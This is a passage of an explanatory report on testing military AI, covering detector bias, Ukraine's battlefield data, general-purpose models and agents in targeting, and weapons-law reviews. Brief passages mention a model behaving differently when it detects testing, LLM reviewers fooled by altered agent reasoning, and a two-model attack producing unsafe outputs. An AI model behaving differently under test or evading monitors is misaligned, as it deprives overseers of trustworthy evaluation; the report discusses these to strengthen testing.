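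Neither method helps with a concept shift, in which the meaning of a familiar image changes. Suppose the opponent's lorries carried ammunition last month and carry refugees along the same road this month. The new frames look like the training frames, so their distance from the training data is close to zero and the detector's confidence is high. Noticing the change requires information from outside the images.

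### Using the weapon only where it was tested

A commander can also leave the detector as it is and use it only where it works well. In the earlier example, the detector's field error was 29 per cent because 70 per cent of the frames showed snow or woodland. If the commander uses it only in open desert, the error falls to 4 per cent.

A time limit works in a similar way, because a scene that matched the test at launch can change while the munition circles. If a civilian vehicle enters the area every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 8 per cent in ten minutes and 63 per cent in two hours. Time limits also help systems that don't learn. If the army had made crews restart the Patriot at Dhahran every eight hours, its clock error would have stayed small enough for it to track the Scud.

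SIPRI reports support for much tighter limits on autonomous weapons. Most of the experts it consulted thought that armies should not use them in populated areas, because these places change more, which makes representative data harder to collect. Most also wanted to limit the weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would rule out attacks on people and on buildings that are military only because of their current use. In those cases the software would have to interpret behaviour, such as a gesture of surrender or a crowd outside a door, and the experts thought bias was most likely to cause harm there. Bruun and Bo add that the user of an autonomous weapon may be unable to check its output after activating it, and so has to exercise control beforehand. Their example of a low-risk use is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians.

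Interceptor drones come close to this. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (2026) mentions interceptors that already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously. A Shahed is military by nature, so the software doesn't have to work out what anybody intends, and there is little civilian air traffic over wartime Ukraine. Falling debris can still kill people.

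These limits reduce the harm from errors more than their frequency. A munition confined to an empty plain may still attack a wreck, which would only waste the munition. But someone has to establish that the plain is empty, perhaps from phone records, which miss people without phones. An opponent who learns of the limits can also exploit them by parking tanks in villages. The case for the limits rests on expert judgement about hypothetical attacks, which is enough to show why the risk should be lower, but not by how much.

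Current practice in Ukraine is already less restrictive than SIPRI's experts wanted. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ*, which relays a New York Times report, describes a control panel on which the operator picks a type of target, such as armoured vehicles or personnel. This limits the type of target, but the experts wanted to exclude personnel altogether. Limits on location are harder to enforce under jamming, because a drone that has lost satellite navigation may not have a reliable position to compare with its permitted area.

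### Ukraine's battlefield data

Maven's scores recovered somewhat after its vendors retrained their algorithms on images of the Russian column near Kyiv. Ukraine now does this kind of retraining on a large scale. Its Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the ministry's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and the ministry keeps adding new ones.

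Some news reports speak of 5 million videos, which would be a much larger collection than 5 million frames. At 25 frames a second, 5 million frames would fill only about 56 hours. In The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026), the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the images came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each supplied an average of 100 frames. Frames from one flight resemble each other, so the number of flights is a better guide to variety, and it is far higher than three weeks on a test range could provide.

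Ukraine is sharing the data with its allies. It announced a partnership with Germany in April 2026 and signed an agreement with Britain in August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Denmark followed with a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). That month Ukraine also decided to merge a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, into Avengers Labs. LB.ua (2026) reports in *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* that more than 150 developers had joined Dataroom and trained almost 400 models for intercepting aerial targets.

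The platform seems to record the detail that testers need. Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, another account of the New York Times report, says that developers can select categories such as tanks in winter or lorries at night, so someone could work out which combinations are missing. But it also says that companies do not view the combat footage directly and instead run their models on it inside a closed computing environment. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, adds that the ministry anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for an outside company to notice a wrong label or a shortcut, and the newest camouflage will be missing from the data for a while.

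Field data omit well-hidden tanks, as the June footage did. The ministry claims, without giving a test method, that its software detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets. This figure has the same problem, because nobody can count the tanks that both the software and the analysts missed.

The collection also covers only one war. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes it as a dataset of Russian military targets, so an ally preparing to fight someone else would still need other images. The first British product may be used in a setting that differs even more from the one where the data was collected. Antoniuk reports that Britain expects to deploy it at a defence site to protect bases from protesters and from hostile actors gathering intelligence, and that airports and prisons could come later. The defence publisher Janes says the first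 project turns fibre-optic cables into sensors. If such a system learned to identify intruders from front-line data, it could classify a protester or a dog walker as a much more serious threat. The developers can prevent this by adding data from British bases, where most people near the fence are harmless.

### Testing again after every update

How often a model needs retraining depends on how quickly the opponent adapts. C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*, a report on an earlier British-Ukrainian agreement, says that drone designs on the battlefield reportedly evolve every six weeks. That figure covers the drones, not their onboard software, but a new camera or airframe changes what the software has to work with. An army that retrained its detector with every new design would field about nine versions a year.

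Each version of the detector needs its own evidence, because retraining changes the numbers inside the network. If the first version completed 300 trials without a failure, those results no longer apply to the detector in use. Repeating the trials for every version would take 2,600 trials a year.

A new version of a model can get the same score as the old one while making different mistakes. Each may get 900 of the same 1,000 frames right, for example, even though the new version corrects 60 old mistakes and makes 60 new ones. An analyst who has learned when to distrust the old version would then have to learn again. A team that retrains on winter footage may also test mainly on winter footage, and so may not find out until June that the detector has become worse at detecting tanks in green woodland.

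Some of the retesting takes little effort. A team can run each new version overnight on a stored set of labelled frames, grouped by condition, and look at every frame that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. It can also run the new version silently on live video beside the old one and examine where they disagree. But the team has to keep some frames aside and replace them as the war changes, or it will gradually tune the detector to the stored set.

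Live trials limit how often a system can be retested, since nobody can fly hundreds of passes every six weeks. Hodge and colleagues say that developers must maintain a system's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough, throughout its working life. An army at war may reasonably decide that an updated detector with a week of testing is better than a thoroughly tested one that can't find the enemy's new drones. But the army should tell the detector's users that the old test results no longer apply, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

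The way companies report success makes this more important. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* reports that the head of a company that built a combat model on the platform claimed a rate of false signals below 5 per cent during training. Even if that is right, the figure applies to one version of the model on data similar to its training data.

### When a person can catch the error

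A human check works if the person has information that the software lacked, enough time to use it, and the freedom to reject the software's result. An analyst can often see for herself that a vehicle marked by the software is a tractor. If the software marks a house as a command centre, the image may not show whether that is correct, and she needs a recent report from another source. SIPRI recommends several layers of verification with this kind of cross-checking. The sources need to be independent, because two reports that draw on the same outdated database can both repeat its errors.

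SIPRI's experts also thought that operators should know what the training data contained, how annotators labelled them and how the system performed in tests. An analyst who knows that the June footage had no combine harvesters will double-check a "tank" that the system identifies in a wheat field in August. SIPRI leaves open whether users can reasonably be expected to spot bias during a fast operation.

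The value of the check depends heavily on how willing people are to disagree with the software. In the earlier example with rare targets, the detector raised 189 flags, of which 90 were right and 99 wrong. Suppose an alert analyst rejects 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones. About 81 per cent of the flags she approves will be correct. If months of routine have made her trust the detector, she may reject only 20 per cent of the wrong flags and hardly any of the right ones. The figure then drops to about 53 per cent, which is only slightly better than the detector's 48 per cent without her.

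Checking also takes staff. If an army wants to attack 1,000 targets in a day and spend half an hour checking each one, it needs 500 hours of work, or about 63 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Six analysts would have less than three minutes per target. SIPRI warns that verification can become a formality at such speeds, and that users' tendency to defer to the system makes this worse.

Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that human supervision can't make up for the many shortcomings of autonomous weapons. It holds that control never lies with the one person at the button, because designers, commanders and the suppliers of other software have already shaped the decision. That is a good reason not to leave everything to the last person in the chain, but it doesn't make her check worthless, since she is often the only one who sees the actual target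 at the time.

The army can inexpensively find what the detector missed by giving analysts a random sample of unflagged frames every day. If they find vehicles in 10 out of 200 frames, the army learns that the detector is missing many vehicles, and roughly how many.

When a drone loses its radio link, its operator can no longer intervene, and the risk depends on when this happens. If jamming cuts the link during the final attack on a target that an operator picked, someone has already checked the target, and the main danger is that the drone switches to a similar object nearby or that a civilian arrives in the final seconds. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also describes drones that enter an area, find a target and act according to their mission settings. If such a drone loses the link before it finds a target, nobody can check the target it then finds.

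Designers could make such a drone abort whenever the link fails, but armies are reluctant to do this because an opponent could then defeat every drone with a jammer. Livingstone reports that Britain wants companies to use the Ukrainian data for technology that works fully with degraded communications or without satellite navigation. Most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target, according to Fakti.bg, but both Russia and Ukraine have used a limited number that do not. Jamming gives both countries a strong reason to build more of these drones, in which limits set before launch have to take the operator's place.

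### Representative data and privacy

Some of these remedies need more data about the people who live in a war zone. SIPRI links datasets that include local religious minorities, family structures and dialects to a lower risk that a system will miss civilians or mistake them for fighters. It also argues that leaving part of the population out of the data could breach an army's duty to take precautions. On this view, the privacy of being left out does little for a civilian, because a planner may count her house as empty.

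Privacy International objects both to how such data is collected and to the claims made for it. To collect it, armed forces watch whole populations through checkpoints, face recognition, phone records and social media, or require biometric registration in exchange for aid. Data-protection laws often exempt military uses, and security technology tends to spread from war to policing. People in an occupied town can't freely refuse, and Biometric Update's *Transparent warfare* notes that informed consent is hard to obtain in military operations.

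Privacy International also argues that more data don't reliably improve accuracy, because large collections can contain more noise and bias as well. It cites reports on Lavender as a sign that extra data can produce many more suggested targets rather than more precise ones. This example is weaker than the general point, because a longer list of targets isn't necessarily less accurate. More data won't correct a definition of "militant" that is too broad, for example, since additional phone records will help the system find more people who fit the wrong definition.

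The conflict is much milder for some tasks than for others. A detector that recognises people in wheelchairs needs pictures of them from above, which volunteers can provide on a test range without any surveillance of civilians. A detector for tanks needs hardly any personal data. A system that classifies people as fighters from their phone calls and movements needs detailed records of ordinary people's lives to learn what innocent behaviour looks like. The limits that SIPRI's experts proposed would therefore also reduce surveillance, since an autonomous weapon that attacks only objects that are military by nature doesn't need to learn people's habits.

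Estimates of civilian presence remain a hard case. They are meant to protect people, and they are better if they include everyone. Rough counts for each district, without names or movements, would often be enough to warn a planner. Privacy International wants strict limits on which data armies may use, where the data come from and what they are used for. Limits on purpose are the hardest to enforce, because a map of where a minority lives can help a planner avoid killing its members but is just as useful to someone who wants to find them.

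## Are general-purpose AI models harder to test for military use?

The imagined drone detector had one task, and its developers collected data for that task. Armed forces now also use general-purpose models, which companies train on broad collections of mostly public text, images and code. Many are large language models, which generate text in response to a request. Armed forces adapt such models by training them further on military examples, giving them standing instructions or connecting them to military databases.

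The company that developed a general-purpose model had no single military use in mind, so testers have no statement of foreseen use to start from. Some companies rule out certain uses. Anthropic's guidelines exclude mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). But a list of excluded uses doesn't show how well the model performs the remaining ones, such as summarising reports on enemy supply lines. The army has to write its own statement for each task and rely on training data that somebody else chose for other reasons.

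An army may not be able to inspect the data a general-purpose model was originally trained on, which would rule out several of the methods described earlier. Testers can't count missing combinations without knowing what the training data contain, and a distance-based monitor needs the features of the training examples. They can still run tests that need only the model's answers, such as changing one condition at a time. They can also measure the coverage of any examples the army added, but not of the original training data. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that a US Air Force colonel warned about language models that may have had no training on military jargon and acronyms. A buyer without access to the data can find such gaps only by asking the model questions.

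### Questions the model has seen before

An outside tester can't be sure that the test questions were absent from the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet. That data may include staff-college exercises, published war games and accounts of famous battles, along with their solutions. The model may then answer correctly only because it has memorized the solution, a problem known as test contamination.

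Suppose 60 of the 200 questions in a test were in the model's training data. The model answers all 60 correctly and gets 98 of the other 140 right, so it scores 79 per cent overall but 70 per cent on unfamiliar questions. The army can write new questions and keep them secret, which costs far less than flying a drone over a snowy wood. But with only 100 new questions, the margin of error is about nine points either way, as large as the inflation the testers are trying to detect. Testers can also change the names, map and dates in a published scenario and see whether the model still solves it.

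A separate problem arises if a model can detect that it is being tested and then behaves differently. New test questions would solve this only if the model could not distinguish them from real tasks.

### What the models do now

The Pentagon has made general-purpose models widely available. Its GenAI.mil website began with a version of Google's Gemini. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the addition of xAI's Grok and promised leading models on every classified network.

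The Maven Smart System, whose image-recognition scores fell in snow, now also processes text. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it processes about 6 million pages a day, and that US officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war. In May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a congressional committee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. These figures don't show how much of the work language models did, or how well they did it.

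More than 100,000 people use Maven, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), published in September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), published the same month, says it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Each new use of the platform, and each new model inside it, needs its own test. Il Foglio reports that OpenAI has replaced Anthropic as a supplier for Maven. If that is right, test results for tasks that relied on Anthropic's model may not hold for its replacement, even if the screens look the same.

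In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department promises rigorous testing and says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". CDAO describes the network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and MeriTalk lists predictive targeting among its uses. The contractors include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra.

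One promise of testing has to cover a very wide range of tasks. Writing a campaign plan takes weeks and has no single right answer, while checking whether a lorry has moved takes seconds and has one. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the programme described enthusiasm across the department for letting people build their own agents, but said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. If 1,000 units each built one agent, and each agent took one tester a week to test, the work would take one tester about 20 years.

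### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force has published some results from DASH-2, a summer 2025 experiment in Las Vegas with planning tools of this general kind. Six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build software to choose aircraft and weapons for a given set of targets. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times as fast, at 1.25 plans a second against one every 320 seconds.

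Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Such a weapon follows its target's heat, which clouds can block. Breaking Defense notes that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

The 400-fold figure measures only writing speed. If an officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three. But she has more plans to choose from, and the staff's plans may need checking too.

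The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more favourable account, in which the software's accuracy was on a par with human performance. It adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. The comparison with human performance doesn't contradict Claude, since the staff may have made as many mistakes as the software.

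The cloud error looks like a result of missing context rather than biased data. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude says that the plan "didn't factor in" the infrared sensor and the weather, and attributes this to the short development time. Henley's official account adds that limits in the simulation kept weather from being fully integrated in the DASH series, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Even well-trained software can't avoid cloud if it has no information about it. The problem in the other case was fixed in two weeks, too little time to produce a new dataset, which also suggests a fault in how a team built its tool.

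Biased data can't be ruled out, because the public accounts don't describe what the tools were trained on or what information each one received. The accounts also don't establish that the tools in DASH-2 were language models. A consultant quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* warned that a targeting model trained on historic information will be biased towards it, but he was speaking generally.

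Testers could separate the two explanations by repeating the problem and stating clearly that thick cloud covers the target. If the tool then chose a radar-guided weapon, its earlier error would have come from missing context. If it still chose the infrared-guided one, the fault would lie in what it had learned or in how it used the information.

Missing context is easier to fix than biased data, but an ordinary test can overlook it just as easily. If neither the tool nor the simulator includes weather, the test won't show that weather could make the plan fail.

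### Can broad training make a model sturdier?

Broad training may help a general-purpose model in conditions that its military users never prepared for. A detector trained only on footage of grassland in June has no information about snow, whereas the millions of documents used to train a general-purpose model probably include descriptions of snow, infrared sensors and how cloud affects those sensors. If the model fails to account for the weather, an instruction to check the forecast may be enough to correct it. The detector would need a winter of new footage.

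The Air Force's next experiment, DASH-3, offers some support. It used problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48 per cent of which were viable. The best tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were viable.

The comparison between the people and the AI tools was uneven. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and that the people often forgot details under deliberate time pressure. The winning company had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could process them. The 97 per cent score is also that of the best tool, which was chosen after the results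 were in. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH-3 shows that software can do well on unfamiliar problems after somebody has prepared the facts, but not that broad training was the reason. To establish that, the Air Force would have to give the same briefing to a broadly trained tool and a narrowly trained one, and compare how much each tool's performance dropped from familiar to unfamiliar problems. The radar experiments made a similar comparison for images and found that broader pre-training helped much more with a new sensor than with a new scene.

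Even if broad training makes a model more robust, it can also make the model harder to test. The model may fail less often than a narrow one, but its failures may be harder to predict because nobody outside the company knows what data it was trained on. At a conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, recommended starting with narrow uses because operators then have a fairly good idea of what a right answer looks like. An army can follow this advice with a general-purpose model by giving it one task and testing it on that task.

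### When a model becomes an agent

An agent is a model combined with memory, software tools and a control program that lets it work through many steps towards a goal. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) extracted 240 testing practices from public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind these practices. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

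| Testers assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| they can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | it puts together new sequences of actions to reach its goal |
| they can specify its inputs in advance | it chooses which sources to consult |
| its connections to other systems are fixed | it can gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process | each step affects the next, and memory can carry over |
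| results stay valid until somebody changes the system | its memory can change its behaviour without a new version |
| its objective stays the same | it can reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | the parts exchange free text that nobody specified |
| an operator can understand it and intervene in time | it acts quickly, changes and delegates work |

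Richard and colleagues illustrate the first row with an agent that proposes two moves. One sends a maintenance unit to another support area. The other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before the main force attacks. Both moves reassign one unit, so a tester who samples one case from that class could miss the dangerous one.

An agent that chooses its own sources of information, as in the second row, undermines designed experiments. If a tester adds fog to a scenario and the agent responds by consulting different sensors, both the conditions and the agent's information have changed, so the tester cannot tell which change caused a worse result.

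Mistakes also accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 30-step task without a mistake only about 55 per cent of the time. In practice, errors are not independent, because an early mistake can lead to later ones. Repeated tests may also share errors. If runs that start from the same memory have a correlation of 0.2, 50 of them provide about as much information as five independent runs (50/(1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6).

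Memory can change an agent's behaviour without a software update. An updated drone detector has a new version number, so the army knows to test it again. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. The agent includes its own guesses along with the sightings, without marking which is which. After a month its behaviour may have changed considerably, but the software version is the same, so current practice doesn't call for a new test.

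### How much confidence is left?

Richard and colleagues divide the case for fielding a system into claims about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. They think agents mainly weaken the argument. Testers can run a test honestly and get correct results that still don't justify a conclusion about the agent in the field.

They conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They set out ten narrower claims that could hold up if the methods for testing them mature. The army could claim, for example, that it trusts an agent in one limited role, that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable, and that software checks every high-consequence action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. Others concern whether testers can tell a real change in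 behaviour from ordinary variation, find its cause and correct it in time.

The proposed methods differ in how well they work. A rule that blocks an agent from reassigning units without authorisation is fairly easy to test, because the software only has to check for a specific action. A rule against misunderstanding the commander's intent is much harder to write. Having a second language model review the agent's steps saves testers a great deal of labour, but Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, increased such a reviewer's false positives by up to 90 per cent. They consider these reviewers better suited to exploration than to certification.

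Agents that work as a team need to be tested as a team. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The models are old and were not part of a military system, so the figures may not carry over, but the experiment shows that approving each agent separately isn't enough. Richard and colleagues therefore want an army to reconsider its approval whenever it adds an agent to a team.

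Testers can gather some evidence only once an agent is in use. One proposal is to keep an unchanged copy of the version they approved, give it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its behaviour with the deployed agent's. Test results would also expire when a specified condition was met, and a named owner would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Nobody has yet settled how large a change should trigger a new test.

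The paper has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It relies on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already do some of what it recommends. Its argument is inferred from how agents work, not from experiments on military systems, and many of its recommended methods come from recent preprints. It also excludes language models that answer a single request and retain nothing. Many of the difficulties it describes therefore come from the memory, tools and freedom that people add to a general-purpose model, which an army can choose to limit.

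Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for the last assumption in the table, that an operator can understand the agent and step in. The Pentagon's promise that commanders remain in charge depends on this assumption. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent recommends new tasks for units as their status changes, so officers have the least time for each recommendation when the fighting is heaviest. If officers approve nearly everything, it could mean that the agent is very good or that they approve out of habit. Richard and colleagues want armies to record when operators reject a recommendation and why. An army could also include deliberately bad recommendations in an exercise and count how many the officers reject.

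## What do weapons law and military test rules require, and is it enough?

Before an army can put the armoured-vehicle detector in a munition, lawyers have to decide whether its use would be legal. For a machine-learning system, they need much of the same evidence as the engineers do.

### A legal check before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this check a weapons review. Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result.

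The article binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined, though the United States has reviewed its weapons for decades as a matter of policy. A 2006 ICRC guide said the duty arguably applies to every state. Türkiye disagrees. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of talks in September 2026, its delegate accepted a paragraph on legal reviews only on the understanding that each state would follow its own obligations.

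A reviewer judges a weapon in its normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, a state does not have to foresee every possible misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. This standard works well for a rifle, which behaves much the same in a town as in a field. For a learning system, expected use corresponds to the foreseen use, F. If a reviewer approves the detector for F and the army then fights in conditions outside F, the approval gives no assurance of how the detector will behave there.

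Lawyers can disagree about what counts as expected use. Suppose an army bought its last three drones for one region and moved all three to another within two years. The fourth drone is officially for the first region only, but a reviewer could reasonably expect another move and ask for data from the second region.

Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", so a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. For example, the detector might be acceptable on open ground in clear weather but not on a crowded road. Mexico's delegate at the same talks said legal reviews were necessary to identify such conditions in advance, according to another United Nations transcript.

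A loitering munition is clearly a weapon, but Article 36 may not cover software that only marks images for an analyst. Some lawyers would call such software a means or method of warfare because it influences attacks, while others would treat it like a map. If the narrower reading is right, a state could use a system like Lavender or Maven without a weapons review.

### What a reviewer needs to know about the data

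International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. No treaty specifies the minimum accuracy this requires. In an earlier example, about 99 per cent of the objects a detector flagged were targets when half of all objects were targets, but only 48 per cent were when one object in a hundred was a target. In the second setting, a munition that attacked every flagged object would attack the wrong object more than half the time. A reviewer who knows only the 99 per cent figure could easily approve the munition for both settings.

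The reviewer needs to know how common targets will be, and where, when and with which sensors the developers collected their data. The reviewer should see results for each condition, not only average scores, because the law may permit the weapon in one condition and prohibit it in another. Each result should include the number of test cases behind it.

Labelling instructions matter too. In the imagined project, it was unclear whether an armoured ambulance counted as an armoured vehicle. The law protects medical vehicles, so this is a legal question as well as an engineering question about consistency. If the annotators gave ambulances the same label as troop carriers, the munition would treat both as targets, and each attack on an ambulance would count as a success in its test score.

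SIPRI suggests that reviewers look for bias systematically, for example by comparing a system's outputs across demographic groups or by requiring training data from several contexts. Such comparisons are unreliable when the test includes few examples of a group. Suppose a system misses 10 per cent of standing adults and 25 per cent of people in wheelchairs. If the test has 20 pictures of people in wheelchairs, there is about a 9 per cent chance that the system will miss two or fewer, and the reviewer will not see that it does worse on this group. With 100 pictures, the chance of overlooking the difference this way is well below 1 per cent.

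The state may be unable to get the information because companies keep training data secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI does not know how many other states take this position. A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. UNIDIR recommends that buyers either set standards for the system or require precise details of its data and intended use, so they can adapt their rules of engagement to any remaining bias.

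### When does an approval run out?

The most detailed international attempt to answer this question is the *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), a draft by the UN-backed Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It calls for a new check when a modification has "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. Retraining the detector could have such an impact.

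It is hard to decide which changes count as "significant". Suppose two versions of the detector each get 900 of 1,000 test frames right, but the old version flags 2 of the 50 ambulances as targets and the new one flags 9. An engineer who compares only total scores would miss this change, which a lawyer should consider serious. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, recommends deleting "significant" because the word makes the rule too permissive.

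Without the word, however, every small repair to the targeting software could require a legal review. If each review took two months and the army retrained its detector every six weeks, the lawyers would fall further behind with every version. One solution is for the lawyers to review the updating procedure and approve a fixed set of tests in advance, with limits for particular errors such as attacks on ambulances. An update within those limits could go ahead, and one outside them would return to the lawyers.

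The December draft ties the new check to changes in the weapon, so moving an unchanged detector from desert to snow would not trigger one. The draft deals with this case only indirectly, by prohibiting use when users cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. That leaves the decision to a commander, who may be in a hurry, rather than a reviewer. But the move also changes the expected use on which the original approval depended, so it should trigger a new review under the logic of Article 36.

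A change of owner should also prompt a new review. Article 36 applies to acquiring a weapon as well as developing one, so a state can't rely on the seller's review alone. A munition trained on Russian vehicles in Ukraine may have passed a sound review there, but a buyer on another continent expects different vehicles, different civilians and a different share of targets.

Some systems could also change their own behaviour without an update. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. This would help with a munition that widens its own search area, but it may not cover an agent whose accumulated notes gradually change its judgement while its formal parameters stay the same.

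### Can a review find bias?

Arms control has mostly looked at a weapon and its intended uses. But bias in a learning system depends on its history, such as where its data came from and which settings its developers had in mind. UNIDIR warned in 2018 that weapons reviews, at least in their traditional form, "do not necessarily capture" such information. For example, two detectors can have the same hardware, manual and test score, and still fail in different places because one was trained on footage filmed in June and the other on footage filmed in January.

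Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson had already proposed a partial remedy in a 2012 article that UNIDIR cites. They argued that lawyers, engineers and operators need to work together when reviewing complex weapons. The engineer can explain what a test result covers, the operator can say how soldiers will use the weapon in practice, and the lawyer can set limits on use that account for technical weaknesses. SIPRI's 2025 report goes further, describing reviews as essential points for checking whether the data represent the intended environment.

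These views are compatible. UNIDIR's criticism applies to a lawyer who receives a brochure and a summary of test results, but much less to a team that can open the dataset, count the conditions missing from it and order another trial. Even the best team can't see what the developers never recorded. Article 36 allows a state to set up such a team, but its wording doesn't require one.

### Is reducing bias already a legal duty?

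No treaty on the conduct of war mentions bias, but SIPRI argues that a duty to address it can follow from three existing principles, each concerning a different part of an attack.

*Distinction* requires armies to attack only military objectives. An army breaks this rule if it directs an attack at civilians, but a mistaken attack is not automatically a breach. Whether it is one depends largely on how specific the law requires a target profile (the set of features that mark something as a target) to be. Some experts think a very general profile conflicts with the duty to judge each person or object in context. Others think the law gives armies broad discretion. SIPRI's middle position is that an unreasonable criterion that leads to foreseeable and systematic errors falls outside any such discretion and may be unlawful.

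*Precautions in attack* require an army to do everything feasible to verify its targets and to take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI points out that this duty begins during planning, and argues that it may extend to software design, including the choice of representative data and proxies. A developer who used only Western media reports as data might therefore have failed to exercise due diligence. Nobody has to prove that the army intended harm, since negligence may be enough. In SIPRI's view, an officer who accepts a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking the target would also breach this duty, rather than the principle of distinction.

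*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a planner expects three civilian deaths, based on software that estimates civilian presence from active phones. If only 60 per cent of local people have phones, a simple correction raises the estimate to five (3/0.6). The legal test is what he could reasonably have foreseen. If the 60 per cent figure was in the software's manual, he should have made the correction. If nobody could have known it, the underestimate alone would not make the attack unlawful.

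All three arguments therefore depend on whether somebody should have foreseen the bias, so test records matter legally. A report showing that a system often fails to detect people in wheelchairs makes later harm foreseeable, and an army that never ran the test can hardly claim it was careful just because it didn't know about the problem. But the law doesn't specify how many groups or conditions a careful army has to test.

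SIPRI discusses only unfair treatment of people, but its reasoning applies equally to errors caused by snow. An army that uses a detector trained on summer data in a winter war can foresee snow. If the detector then mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, the people who chose the data and approved the deployment face the same questions about whether they took enough care.

Another rule, the prohibition on adverse distinction, comes closer to an explicit ban on bias. It forbids treating people unfavourably on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It can cover indirect discrimination, as when a camp serves all prisoners the same meals regardless of religious restrictions. The rule clearly protects people in an army's power, but it is disputed whether it also applies to choosing targets. If it does, using software that consistently misses members of a minority when estimating civilian presence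 could breach it.

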